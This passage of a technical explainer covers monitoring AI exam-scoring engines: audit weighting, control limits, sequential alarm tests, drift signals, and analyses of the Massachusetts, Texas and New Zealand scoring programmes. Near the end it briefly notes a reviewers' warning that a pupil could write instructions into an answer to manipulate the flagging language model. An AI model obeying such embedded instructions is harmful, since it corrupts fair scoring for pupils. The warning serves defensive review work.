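| 0.80 to 0.90 | 20,000 | 200 | 1 in 100 | 18 | 1,800 |
| 0.90 or more | 60,000 | 200 | 1 in 300 | 4 | 1,200 |

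The weighted estimate is 3,000 errors in 80,000 answers, or 3.75%, whereas the unweighted average would be 22 in 400, or 5.5%. The weighted estimate has a standard error of 0.90 points, only slightly lower than the 0.95 points from a simple random sample of 400. Auditing more heavily near the threshold is mainly useful for learning about the answers that changing the threshold would affect.

*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) uses the same weights to adjust a threshold based on audit results. The system sends every low-confidence case to a human and spot-checks a random share of the rest. With a 5% spot-check, each error found among the confident cases counts as 20. Spot-checking removes the need to label every accepted case, the main drawback of the adaptive thresholds described earlier. The paper's guarantee doesn't require calibrated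 confidence, but it assumes that the human auditor is always right.

The weights are correct only if the recorded probabilities match the answers' actual chances of selection. If markers skip long answers in the audit queue, those answers' actual chances are lower than recorded, and the estimate will be wrong. Delays can also distort the estimate. Suppose 40 answers enter the audit in one week, and markers and experts quickly settle 30 of them, finding one error. The other ten are disputed, and three turn out to be errors. The early estimate of the error rate would be 3.3%, and the final one 10%. The operator should therefore group audit results by the date of the engine's score, and wait until nearly all of a week's cases have a verdict before estimating that week's error rate.

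Targeted checks correct scores better than random audits, in which most of the outputs are already right. In a study by Singla and colleagues, one model gave 66% of candidates the right overall score. That rose to 72% when experts rescored a random 20% of responses, and to 82% when the researchers favoured the responses whose correction was most likely to change a candidate's overall score. However, an operator also needs a random sample, because the error rate among targeted cases doesn't apply to the rest.

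### Control limits for both rates

Both rates vary from week to week even when nothing has changed. Control limits show how much variation to expect. A common choice is three standard deviations either side of the usual rate $\bar{p}$:

$$\bar{p} \pm 3\sqrt{\frac{\bar{p}\,(1-\bar{p})}{n}}$$

Suppose the exam season lasts ten weeks, with 10,000 answers a week and a usual deferral rate of 20%. This formula gives a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points, so the limits are 18.8% and 21.2%. These limits are probably too narrow, because answers in the same week come from the same schools and questions, which makes weekly rates vary more than they would if the answers were independent. The operator can instead use the standard deviation of last year's weekly rates. If that was 1.5 points, the limits become 15.5% and 24.5%, and the overconfident year's 8% is still far below the lower limit.

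The lower limit on the deferral rate matters as much as the upper one, because a falling rate can mean that the engine has become overconfident. A within-batch rule always defers the same share of cases, so the deferral rate can't change. The operator should then track the confidence value at the cut-off instead.

For the error rate, $n$ is the number of accepted answers in each audit check. The next table shows the upper limit for three audit sizes when the usual rate is 3.75%. The last two columns give the chance of an alarm if the error rate doubles and if it rises to 13.9%, the rate in the overconfident year.

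| Audited per check | Usual errors | Alarm at | Chance of alarm at 7.5% | Chance of alarm at 13.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (one week) | 1.5 | 6 | 8% | 49% |
| 200 (five weeks) | 7.5 | 16 | 43% | over 99% |
| 400 (whole season) | 15 | 27 | 74% | over 99% |

If the error rate stays at 3.75%, each check has less than a 0.5% chance of a false alarm. There is no useful lower limit, because three standard deviations below 3.75% is less than zero in the smaller audits and less than 1% in the largest.

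Weekly checks would detect the overconfident year after about two weeks on average, but they would detect a doubling of the error rate at some point in the season only about 55% of the time. A single check on all 400 answers would detect the doubling 74% of the time, but only after the engine had scored everyone. An operator would like to add up evidence over the season and still be able to act in any week.

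### Checking often without raising false alarms

Combining evidence over several weeks is difficult because each test is another chance for a false alarm. If a weekly test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and each week's data are independent, the chance of at least one in ten weeks is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or 40%. If each test instead uses all the data so far, the tests share data, so the chance of at least one false alarm rises more slowly, but it still rises.

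In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) use simulated data to show that repeated checks raise the chance of error. They used a standard lower bound on an average, designed to be too high 10% of the time. It performed as intended when they calculated it once, at a fixed sample size. When they recalculated it as the data grew to 1,000 cases, the share of runs in which it was too high at least once soon passed 10%. An operator can divide the 10% among all the planned checks, but this makes the test too cautious because it ignores the overlap between checks.

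Podkopaev and Ramdas replace the standard bound with one that holds at every sample size at once. Their procedure is as follows:

1. Use labelled cases from the earlier period to calculate an upper bound $U$ on the model's earlier error rate, with a chance $\delta_S$ that the bound is too low.
2. Choose a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the largest increase in the error rate that would not justify any action.
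3. After each new labelled case or batch, calculate a lower bound $L_t$ on the current error rate. The chance that this bound is ever too high, at any time, is at most $\delta_T$.
4. Raise an alarm when $L_t > U + \varepsilon$.

The chance of ever raising a false alarm is then at most $\delta_S + \delta_T$, however often the operator checks. The current rate in this test can be an average over all cases since monitoring began, so it can change over time.

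The bounds that Podkopaev and Ramdas recommend for changing data can't be worked out by hand, but an operator can run a related test in a spreadsheet. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) treats monitoring as a series of bets against the claim that the error rate is within a fixed limit. If the bets make a lot of money, the claim is probably false.

Suppose the year 1 audit covered 1,390 accepted answers and found 52 errors. The upper bound on that year's error rate, with a 5% chance of being too low, is 4.7%. Adding a tolerance of 1.3 points gives a limit of 6%. The operator starts with a score of 1 and updates it after each audited answer in year 2:

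- If the engine was wrong, multiply the score by 0.12/0.06, or 2.
- If the engine was right, multiply it by 0.88/0.94, or about 0.936.

The 0.12 is the higher error rate that the operator is betting on. If the true rate is exactly 6%, the average multiplier is 0.06 × 2 + 0.94 × 0.936, or 1, so the score doesn't grow on average. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the score ever reaches 20 and sets off a false alarm to 1 in 20, or 5%. Allowing for the uncertain bound from year 1 raises this limit to 10%.

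If three of the first 80 audited answers were wrong, about the year 1 rate, the score would be 0.05. If 11 were wrong, it would be 21.6, and the operator would raise the alarm. In the overconfident year, the alarm takes about 80 audited answers on average, or two weeks at 40 a week. That is no faster than the weekly control limits, but the operator can keep checking for as long as the test runs.

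Smaller increases in the error rate take more answers to detect. If the rate rose to 10% instead of 13.9%, the test would need about 330 answers. Below about 8.7% the score tends to shrink, so this bet might never detect a rise to 8%. More advanced methods adjust the size of the bet as results come in, which helps with smaller increases. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) finds that the expected delay of another method also gets shorter as the increase in error gets larger.

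The test also responds slowly after a long run of good results. After 400 audited answers at the year 1 rate, the score would be about 0.0000003. If the engine then became overconfident, it would take about 460 more answers for the score to reach 20. The simplest remedy is to start a new test each season. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test with every labelled case and raising an alarm when any of these tests reaches its threshold. The guarantee then concerns the average time to a false alarm. For that average to be at least 4,000 audited answers, or ten years at 400 a year, the threshold for each test should be 4,000 instead of 20. Detecting the overconfident year would then take at most about 215 answers on average.

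### Getting more from a small audit

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, extended the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas to use unlabelled cases as well. A second model guesses the right output for every case. The operator works out the first model's apparent error rate by treating those guesses as correct, then uses the audited cases to remove the bias. In its simplest form, the estimate is

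$$\text{apparent rate on unaudited cases} + (\text{true rate} - \text{apparent rate})\text{ on audited cases}$$

Suppose the second model disagrees with the exam engine on 12% of unaudited answers and 11% of audited ones, and 3.75% of the engine's audited answers are actually wrong. The estimated error rate is then 12% + (3.75% − 11%), or 4.75%. This estimate is right on average however bad the second model is, but it is more precise than the audit alone only if the second model tends to disagree when the engine is wrong. The method therefore relies less on the second model when its disagreements have been worse at predicting the engine's errors.

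In a test on images with increasing noise, the researchers gave the monitor one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones at each step. The model's average error passed the limit at step 600. The monitor raised an alarm at about step 800 when it used only the labelled cases, and at about step 760 when it also used the unlabelled ones. In a test on questions for a language model, the average error passed the limit at step 280, and the alarms came at about steps 530 and 500. Adding unlabelled cases shortened the delay by 20% in the image test and 12% in the language test. The delays were still long, even though the researchers had allowed a false-alarm chance of up to 25%. An exam programme would gain more from doubling a small audit than from adding a second model, unless human marking were very expensive.

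### Signals that need no labels

Audit results take time, so many operators also watch signals that they can calculate as soon as the model runs.

An operator can monitor the distribution of confidence by comparing this week's average confidence, or the share of cases in each confidence band, with last year's. The deferral rate is a simple summary of the same information. Treating a stable distribution as evidence of stable accuracy assumes that cases at a given confidence are still correct as often as they were last year. In the overconfident year they were correct less often, and confidence rose as accuracy fell.

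Input drift tests compare the cases themselves. For exam answers, the comparison might cover length, vocabulary or the share of unfamiliar words. An operator who relies on these tests assumes that errors become more common when the inputs change and stay at the same rate when they don't. Either assumption can be wrong. Podkopaev and Ramdas tested a classifier of handwritten digits on images with motion blur, a zigzag line or a shift in position. Only the shift in position consistently raised the error rate beyond their tolerance, though it is arguably the mildest of the three changes to a human eye.

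With large samples, a drift test can detect changes too small to matter. If there were 100,000 answers in each year, a change in average length of 0.02 standard deviations would be 4.5 standard errors from zero. That is highly significant, though the change would hardly affect the scoring. An operator should therefore set limits on the size of a change, based on how much the inputs varied between past years in which accuracy did not fall.

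The third signal is an estimate of accuracy from confidence. If the engine's average confidence on accepted answers is 95%, the operator estimates that 95% of them are right. This estimate is correct only if confidence is calibrated on the new data. In the overconfident year, an operator who saw an average confidence of 95% would have estimated an error rate of 5%, when the true rate was 13.9%.

Prati and de Faria use a similar estimate for cases that have no label yet, and replace it when the label arrives. They find that the bias depends on how well calibrated the model's probabilities are. On some real datasets, their correction recovered the share of each class that the model identified, but it only partly corrected other measures. Zhang and colleagues also tested a monitor that used no labels, and it raised no alarm on the noisy images during the period they studied. They point out that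 such monitors depend on assumptions about calibration that are hard to check.

None of the three signals detects confident errors, because each depends only on the inputs and the model's response to them. When a new rubric requires a quotation, as in the earlier example, the inputs and the model's response stay the same while the correct score changes, and only a human judgement can reveal that change.

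Label-free signals are still useful for deciding when to audit more. If the deferral rate moves outside its limits in the second week, the operator can audit 200 accepted answers at once instead of waiting five weeks for the regular audit to reach that number. The extra answers need their own sampling weights, and the operator shouldn't reduce the regular audit in weeks when the signals stay within their limits.

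### When the human standard moves

An audit compares the engine's scores with human markers' scores, so a change in the markers can look like a change in the engine. If markers become stricter, the measured error rate rises even though the engine gives the same scores. If the operator then refits the engine on the new marks, it will learn the stricter standard and the measured error rate will go back down, but this year's pupils will have received lower scores than last year's for the same work.

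Training alone doesn't rule this out. *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*, a page from the Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education, explains that the state's scorers must pass a qualifying set before they can score a question. Passing shows that scorers meet the standard at the start, but they can still become stricter or more lenient over the following weeks.

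Giving markers some of last year's answers, as described earlier, can detect this, provided the operator mixes them unlabelled into the current queue. Suppose 200 of these answers averaged 2.60 last year and average 2.45 this year. If the score changes on individual answers have a standard deviation of 0.6, the standard error of the average change is about 0.04, so a drop of 0.15 is much larger than chance would explain. If scores are whole points, the drop could mean that markers now give about 15% of answers one point less. That alone could raise the engine's measured error rate by as much as 15 percentage points.

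If nobody intended to change the standard, the operator should retrain the markers and re-mark the affected audit cases before changing the engine. If the agency has revised the rubric, experts need to rescore the old answers under the new rubric, and the engine needs retraining. Spreading the old answers over the season, say 20 a week, helps show when the change began.

The operator can also test the engine by running the same answers through it again, which takes minutes and needs no new marking. An unchanged engine should give exactly the same scores and confidence as last year, so any difference points to a software fault or an unannounced update.

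### Reading the two rates together

The next table combines the deferral rate with the error rate on accepted cases. A rate is "moving" if it is outside its control limits in either direction, but the responses to a moving error rate apply only when it has risen.

| Deferral rate | Error rate | Likely causes | Check that separates them | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | Nothing important has changed, or the audit is too small to show it | Width of the audit's interval; errors on each question | Keep the policy, and enlarge the audit if the interval is too wide |
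| Moving | Stable | More or fewer borderline cases; a harmless drift in confidence | Accuracy of humans and model on cases near the threshold | Recalibrate or change the threshold; add markers if deferring the extra cases helps |
| Stable | Moving | A new rubric, drifting markers, a loss of error ranking or a software fault | Old answers given to markers and to the engine; then errors by confidence | Retrain markers if they have drifted. Retrain the model for a new rubric or lost ranking. Suspend automatic decisions for a fault |
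| Moving | Moving | Harder questions, a different cohort or an overconfident model | Errors by confidence and by correct score | Recalibrate or change the threshold if the ranking holds. Otherwise retrain, and raise the human share if humans do better |

The operator can check whether less confident answers are still more likely to be wrong by splitting the audited answers into halves by confidence. If confidence were unrelated to errors, each half should contain about 28 of the 56 errors from the overconfident year, with a standard deviation of about 4. Finding 36 or more in the less confident half would be good evidence that a higher threshold would remove a disproportionate share of the errors.

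The operator should use that result to decide how to use the markers' time. If the ranking holds, as it did in the overconfident year, going back to deferring a fifth of answers recovers some of the lost accuracy. Suspending automatic scoring would recover slightly more, but markers would have five times as many answers to score. If the ranking is lost, and markers are right on 85% of answers and the engine on 84%, sending another tenth of the answers to markers adds only 0.1 percentage points. The operator then needs a better model or better markers, because changing the threshold cannot raise accuracy much.

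A change in the cohort can raise the overall error rate, which is easy to mistake for a decline in the engine's accuracy. Suppose that, among accepted answers to a one-point question, the engine wrongly marks 8% of those that deserve zero and 2% of those that deserve the point. If the share that deserve zero rises from 30% to 50%, the overall error rate rises from 3.8% to 5.0%, even though the engine is as accurate as before on each kind of answer. Prati and de Faria therefore group cases by their correct output and monitor the error rate in each group. In their experiments, a detector that did this raised no extra false alarms when only the groups' proportions changed, whereas detectors based on the overall error rate did.

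If the separate rates are steady, the operator can correct the confidence for the new proportions, as described earlier, before considering full retraining. Checking whether the rates are steady requires enough audited answers of each kind. If only 3% of answers get the top score, an audit of 400 answers will include about 12 of them.

### An error in the Massachusetts state tests

When Massachusetts's essay-scoring engine failed in 2025, a teacher noticed the problem, although the state already had a human check in place. The state's Department of Elementary and Secondary Education (DESE) uses the engine to give a first score to essays in grades 3 to 8 of the Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System (MCAS), and trained human scorers also score 10% of them. Essays that the engine can't score go to a human.

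A technical fault led to wrong scores on about 1,400 of 750,000 essays, according to Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025). A teacher at an elementary school in Lowell saw that some pupils' scores didn't match their essays. The district's assistant superintendent reviewed three of the essays. Two scores were off by one and two points, and she gave a six to the third essay, which had been scored zero out of seven. The state's testing contractor, Cognia, then investigated and had the affected essays rescored.

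The public details are not fully consistent. The state said the fault affected one or two pupils in each of 145 districts, but 1,400 essays would be about ten per district. Lowell's account dates the discovery to mid-July, during the period for reporting discrepancies, but Massachusetts DESE's *2025 Assessment and Accountability Reporting Schedule* (2025) gives tentative dates of 6 to 11 August for that period. The department did confirm the fault and said it resolved the problem in early August.

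If the fault and the 10% check were both random, humans would have scored about 140 of the affected essays. Boston.com's report doesn't explain why these scores didn't reveal the problem sooner. The fault involved 0.19% of essays, which may have been too few to noticeably change the average disagreement rate. If humans and the engine normally disagree on 30% of essays, the standard error of that rate in a check of 75,000 essays would be 0.17 percentage points, so an increase of 0.19 points would look like ordinary variation.

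A rise in large disagreements would have been easier to spot. If the engine and a human normally differ by four or more points on one essay in 10,000, the check would find seven or eight such essays a year, and a control limit three standard deviations above that would be about 16. If only 40 of the 140 faulty scores had been as far off as the zero in Lowell, the count would have been close to 50. An operator can therefore learn more from the same audit by tracking the size of the errors as well as their number.

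A smaller programme couldn't rely on a random audit, because a sample of 400 essays would have only about a 53% chance of including any of the faulty scores. For failures this rare and serious, a targeted rule is more practical, such as sending every long essay with a score of zero to a human.

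## Auditing two exam programmes from their published figures

Texas and New Zealand both mark writing tests by machine, send some answers to people, and publish the results. In Texas, two markers independently read some of the low-confidence answers, so the figures allow a rough estimate of how much deferral raised accuracy. New Zealand's markers read only answers that the exam authority picked as risky, so its figures show much less about the effect of deferral.

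### Three routes to a Texas marker

The Texas figures cover the STAAR reading and language arts tests of April 2024, which produced 9,690,388 responses to 24 questions. Sixteen were short-answer questions worth one or two points, and the other eight were essays, which markers score separately for ideas and for language conventions.

Cambium built the first engines using field-test responses from spring 2022 for ten questions and from spring 2023 for the other 14. A few days after testing closed on 19 April, it rebuilt every engine using the new human scores available by then and rescored all the responses.

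The engine gives zero to responses that are blank, too short or mostly copied from the passage. These made up about 2% of short answers and 10% of essays, and no marker sees them. The others can reach a marker by the three routes described earlier, which the Texas Education Agency lists in the order shown below. The unusual responses include essays that the engine's two models score very differently.

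| Route | Short answers | Essays |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 9.8% | 9.0% |
| Unusual response | 1.6% | 3.7% |
| Low confidence | 16.3% | 16.5% |
| All responses scored by humans | 27.8% | 29.2% |

Overall, humans scored 28.2% of responses. The agency's report gives the engine's share as 72.2% in one place, which would make the total 100.4%. The share calculated from the counts is 71.8%, which the report also gives later.

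Cambium trains each engine on 70% of the human-scored responses, uses 15% to combine the engine's two models, and holds back the last 15% for testing. It also fits the confidence model on that last 15% and takes the percentiles from the same responses, which leaves no unused responses for testing the confidence model.

For essays, Cambium standardises the confidence values for ideas and conventions and adds them together. An essay's confidence could be 1.5 standard deviations above average for one and 1.5 below for the other, which would make its total average. The engine would probably keep that essay, even though one of its scores is doubtful.

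During testing, Cambium gave the agency four reports a day. One counted the responses on each route and the human scores that had come back. Another compared engine and human scores on the random sample, a third made the same comparison for each route, and the last covered only low-confidence responses. Together, the reports tracked the deferral rate and the error rate on a random audit.

### Why more than a tenth had low confidence

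A 10th-percentile cut-off sent an average of over 16% of responses to markers because two engines applied it. Markers received every response flagged by either the first engine or the rebuilt one. If each engine flags 10% of responses, the combined share can range from 10%, when both flag the same ones, to 20%, when they never overlap, so an average of 16% is unsurprising.

However, the rate for individual questions ranged from 12.0% to 24.3%, and it exceeded 20% on two of them, a grade 6 short answer (21.1%) and the grade 7 essay (24.3%). Two engines that each flag 10% can flag at most 20% between them, so on both questions at least one engine must have flagged more than its nominal 10%.

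The published rates also understate how much the engines flagged, because they are shares of all responses, including some that could not be counted as low-confidence. Automatic zeros never reach a marker, and the agency seems to count a low-confidence response as random if the random draw has already taken it, since the three routes add up exactly to the total. On the grade 7 essay, automatic zeros were 7.2% of responses and the random draw took 9.3%, leaving 83.5%. The flagged 24.3% is 29.1% of the remaining responses, so at least one engine flagged 14.6% or more of those. The same calculation puts seven of the 24 questions above 20%.

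Cambium had built the first engine on the 2022 field test for six of those seven questions, but for only ten of the 24 overall, so the cut-offs seem to have carried over less well from 2022 than from 2023. The age of the data is one possible reason. Another is question type, since all eight essays are among the ten. Pupils may also have tried less hard in the 2022 field test, which was a separate sitting that didn't count. But the pattern also appears among the short answers alone, where both questions with 2022 data exceeded 20%, compared with one of the 14 with 2023 data.

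The rebuilt engines may also have flagged too many responses. According to a footnote on marker agreement, the responses supplied for the rebuild were mostly ones on which two markers had agreed. Those are probably easier to score than ordinary responses, so their 10th percentile of confidence would be higher, and more than a tenth of ordinary responses would fall below it.

Sampling error alone is an unlikely explanation. The rebuilt cut-off for the grade 7 essay came from 785 held-back essays, and with a sample of that size the true share below the cut-off would usually be between 8% and 12%. Even if two engines each had 12% of essays below the cut-off, with no overlap, the combined share would be only 24%, well short of 29.1%.

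Publishing each engine's rate separately would show which one was responsible. The agency is considering using only the rebuilt engine's flags. It would then raise the confidence threshold or enlarge the random sample to keep the human share at 25%. The 25% share is a workload target and doesn't depend on whether markers do better than the engine on the extra responses.

### What deferral gained on short answers

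In Texas, a second marker independently reads about a quarter of the short answers sent to markers, and an expert settles any disagreement. The next table shows how often two markers agreed and how often the engine matched the final human score. The figures are averages over eight questions of each kind, calculated from the agency's results.

| Short answers | Two markers agree | Engine matches final human score | Engine's lead |
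|---|---|---|---|
| One-point questions, random sample | 93.9% | 95.7% | +1.8 points |
| One-point questions, low confidence | 88.5% | 84.7% | −3.8 points |
| Two-point questions, random sample | 75.8% | 78.5% | +2.8 points |
| Two-point questions, low confidence | 69.4% | 60.4% | −9.0 points |

The engine matched the human score more often than a second marker did on the random sample, but less often on low-confidence answers, by 6.4 points on average. The agency calls its low-confidence routing adequate because the engine does badly on these answers, but routing them to humans helps only if markers do better, as they seem to on short answers.

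The confidence scores also identified errors much better than chance. Low-confidence answers made up about 19% of the short answers that could take this route. The engine differed from the human score on 27.5% of these low-confidence answers, compared with 12.9% of the random sample. Low-confidence answers therefore account for about 5.2 of those 12.9 percentage points, or 40% of the disagreements. On the answers the engine kept, it would have matched a human marker's score about 90% of the time.

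We can estimate the gain from deferral by treating the agreement between two markers as the markers' accuracy, and the engine's agreement with the final score as the engine's accuracy. For each question, we multiply the difference by the number of low-confidence answers. The results add up to about 69,000 more correct scores, or 1.1% of the 6.5 million short answers. The comparison slightly favours the engine, because an expert has already corrected some of the final scores it is compared with, so the true gain may be a little larger.

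Most of the gain came from a few questions. On a two-point question in grade 10, markers agreed with each other on 76.6% of low-confidence answers, and the engine agreed with them on 59.6%. Deferral raised agreement on that question by about 2.7 percentage points. On two one-point questions, one in grade 7 and one in grade 9, the engine did as well as a second marker even on low-confidence answers. Markers scored 135,000 of those answers with no visible gain. A separate threshold for each question could have moved some of that work to the grade 10 question.

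### Essays and unusual responses

The same sum doesn't work for essays. An essay's final score for ideas or conventions adds two markers' scores together, and no essay received a second pair of markers for comparison. The agency does compare single markers with the two models inside the engine:

| Essays, average over ideas and conventions | Random sample | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Two markers agree | 66.5% | 54.9% |
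| First model matches first marker | 66.5% | 52.3% |
| Second model matches second marker | 70.6% | 55.2% |

On low-confidence essays, the models agreed with a marker about as often as a second marker did, so these figures show hardly any advantage from using human markers. On the grade 7 essay, both models did slightly better than a second marker on ideas and conventions. Yet that essay had the highest deferral rate, and 96,136 of its responses went to markers because of low confidence.

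Exact agreement does not measure whether the engine's scores were too high or too low on average. On low-confidence grade 9 essays, the engine's average score for conventions was 1.83 out of 4 and the markers' was 2.27. The two markers' averages were almost identical. If the markers were right, the engine would have scored these essays 0.44 points too low on average. On grade 4 essays it erred in the other direction, averaging 2.52 out of 6 for ideas, compared with the markers' 2.09. Deferral therefore removed some systematic errors from essay scores, even where it had little effect on how often two readings agreed.

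The flags for unusual responses had mixed results. The rebuilt engines flagged about 65,000 responses for unfamiliar words, and on every question experts gave zero to at least 97% of them. The agency may stop sending these responses to humans. That would save expert time, but a new topic could bring unfamiliar words into good answers, so a small random sample would still be worth checking.

The roughly 30,000 essays that the engine flagged for odd scores clearly needed a human reader, since experts gave them a much wider range of scores. On the grade 3 essay, for example, only 8% received zero for ideas.

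### Agreement is not the same as a correct score

Because the human score is final in Texas, the agreement figures can't show how often it is what a careful panel would have given.

One marker's grade can differ widely from a panel's. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of how people and machines grade law exams, describes a study in which 17 American professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. A single professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, where 1 is perfect, while the average of all 17 reached 0.96. In a German mock exam, 15 or 16 people graded each script, and the highest and lowest grades were on average 6.47 points apart on an 18-point scale. Law essays leave more room for judgement than a one-point question about rewriting a sentence, but in both cases one reader's score can differ from the right one.

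For one-point questions, a simple model gives a rough idea of accuracy. Suppose two markers are each right with probability $h$ and make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$\text{agreement} = h^2 + (1-h)^2$$

On low-confidence answers, the markers agree with each other 88.5% of the time, which gives $h = 93.9\%$. The engine agrees with them 84.7% of the time, so if its mistakes are also independent of theirs, it is right on 89.6% of these answers. The markers' advantage is then 4.3 points, close to the 3.8-point gap between the two agreement rates.

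On the random sample, the same model puts accuracy at 96.8% for the markers and 98.8% for the engine. Replacing the engine's scores with a marker's would lower accuracy by about 2 points on that tenth of answers, or 0.2 points overall. The estimate probably overstates the engine's accuracy, because the engine learned from human scores and may repeat the markers' habitual mistakes. But the random sample is meant to measure the engine, which doesn't require replacing any scores. If an expert settled each disagreement between the engine and the marker, as one already does between two markers, both the audit and the final scores would be more accurate.

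Rescoring requests can't fill this gap. According to the Texas Education Agency, a district pays a fee for a rescore unless the score changes, so districts have a reason to send only answers that look underscored. Suppose an engine underscores 50 of 1,000 answers, and teachers appeal 35 of those and 95 of the others. Then 35 of the 130 appeals, or 27%, would succeed, although only 5% of all the answers were underscored. In the spring 2026 figures given earlier, about 21% of requests raised a score, and the actual rate of underscoring could likewise be much lower. Appeals also provide almost no information about scores that are too high, because hardly anyone disputes those.

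### New Zealand's two writing tests

The New Zealand Qualifications Authority uses its own engine to mark a national writing test. Pupils sit one of two versions, in different weeks, and each version has two questions. The engine and the human markers score every answer from 0 to 4 on each of accuracy, content, language and structure, which gives a total out of 16.

In 2025 a commercial engine did the live marking, and the authority used its own engine as a check. After the second test that year, the authority retrained its engine on some of the human-marked answers, and that engine took over the live marking in the first test of 2026. Dong and Darr (2026), in *NZQA Automated Text Scoring (ATS) review*, independently assessed the engine's scores on both tests for the authority. The markers had not seen the engine's scores on either test.

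| | Second test of 2025 | First test of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement on each element | 72.7% | 79.6% |
| Exact agreement on the total | 36.2% | 40.1% |
| Total within one point | 76.4% | 84.5% |
| Engine's average total minus markers' | −0.51 | −0.29 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa, each element | 0.762 | 0.763 |

Nearly all the figures improved, but quadratic weighted kappa, a version of kappa that penalises large differences more heavily, hardly changed. Dong and Darr say the results are consistent with a benefit from retraining, but they don't attribute all of the improvement to it. The questions, pupils and markers were different in 2026, and so was the way the authority chose answers for human marking. In 2025 it chose them using another engine's scores and, unlike in 2026, didn't specifically seek out very low or very high scores.

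The engine had also reached a similar level once before. Dong, Darr and Lawes (2026), in *NZCER review of NZQA's internal Automated Text Scoring (ATS) Model Performance*, found exact agreement of 79.7% on the first test of 2025. Their figure is not directly comparable, because they used answers near the pass mark and counted scores of 0 and 1 as the same. But the later review gives the number of answers with each combination of engine and human scores, so the same merging is possible there:

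| Exact agreement on each element | First test of 2025 | Second test of 2025 | First test of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores of 0 and 1 separate | – | 72.7% | 79.6% |
| Scores of 0 and 1 merged | 79.7% | 77.4% | 80.7% |

Merging the two lowest scores cuts the improvement from 6.9 points to 3.3. In the second test of 2025, the engine gave 0 to about 1,300 answers that markers had given 1. The number was almost the same on all four elements, so these were probably the same answers. In 2026 there were only about 300 such answers. Retraining may have fixed a problem with very weak answers, or the later sample may have contained fewer of them.

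The markers' scores also became more uniform. On content, language and structure, they gave a 3 to 69% of answers in the second test of 2025 and to 75% in 2026. An engine that gave every answer a 3 would therefore have gained 6.6 points in exact agreement on those elements, compared with the real engine's gain of 9.2. On the accuracy element, where a 3 was less common, exact agreement was 69.6% in both tests. Ordinary kappa, which ignores the size of differences, rose from 0.44 to 0.53 averaged over all the elements. The engine probably improved, but by less than the overall rise in exact agreement from 72.7% to 79.6% suggests.

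### Which New Zealand scripts people mark

Markers read about 16,500 scripts (30% of the total), which fall into three groups. About 5,500 are flagged for low confidence or a safety concern, such as a pupil who may be at risk. Up to 1,000 have very low or very high scores from the engine. The largest group, about 10,000, has scores near the pass mark.

Unlike the Texas flag, this low-confidence flag comes from a separate language model that checks whether an answer is on topic, so it mainly finds answers that the engine shouldn't be scoring. The published figures don't show how well it ranks the engine's ordinary scoring errors. The group near the pass mark is selected by the consequences of an error instead of its probability, which is sensible for a pass-or-fail test because a one-point error matters most near the pass mark.

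In the second test of 2025, 1,360 of the flagged scripts, about a quarter, were empty. Software can find empty scripts without a marker, so Dong and Darr recommend removing them and spending the markers' time on other scripts. They also question whether the topic check would catch a pupil who copied out the prompt or the marking criteria, since both are on topic. They warn that a pupil could write instructions into an answer to manipulate the language model used for flagging.

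In 2026 the engine and the marker differed by two points or more in only about 254 of 129,624 comparisons, or 0.2%. Dong and Darr suggest investigating those, especially the ones without a low-confidence flag. In an earlier check of six essays with very large differences, Dong and colleagues found that the system had lost part of the text before the engine scored it. The engine had marked the remaining text reasonably well, so retraining it would not have helped. The authority has since added checks that it expects to catch such cases.

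### Why a random sample is still necessary

The authority chose all three groups for a reason, so the 79.6% describes difficult or important scripts, not the test as a whole. If the engine matched markers on 79.6% of scores in the 30% of scripts they read, then without further assumptions, agreement over all scripts could be anywhere from 24%, if it would match on none of the others, to 94%, if it would match on all of them. Neither extreme is plausible, but marking more scripts from the chosen groups would not narrow the range. The comparison between years has the same problem, because a change in how the authority picks scripts can by itself change the agreement rate.

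Dong and Darr recommend adding a random sample of 500 to 1,000 scripts, perhaps with two markers for each. If agreement on one element is about 80%, a sample of 500 would estimate it to within 3.5 points and a sample of 1,000 to within 2.5. Sampling 1,000 scripts in each of two years would estimate the change between them to within about 3.5 points. That is enough to confirm a rise of 6.9 points, but a rise of 3.3 could still be chance.

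A second marker would also show how closely two people agree on New Zealand's scripts, a figure that is missing and is needed to judge deferral there. Dong and colleagues compare the engine with human agreement rates from published research and from a separate writing trial, where the quadratic weighted kappa between two markers was about 0.6. The engine's figure on the first test of 2025 was higher, at 0.717, but two markers might agree more or less closely on that test's scripts than on the trial's. In Texas, agreement between markers on short answers was 6 points lower when the engine had low confidence. Marking some of the flagged scripts twice would show whether people do better than the engine on them.

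Dong and Darr also suggest reducing the group near the pass mark, or showing markers the engine's score there instead of having them mark blind, because the engine and the markers already agree so often. But the 79.6% agreement is for single elements. On the total for one answer, the engine was more than one point away from the marker 15.5% of the time, which could easily decide whether a pupil near the pass mark passes. Nagl also cites research in which graders moved towards a grade they had already seen. To save time in this group, the authority could mark fewer of the scripts furthest from the pass mark and keep the marking blind.
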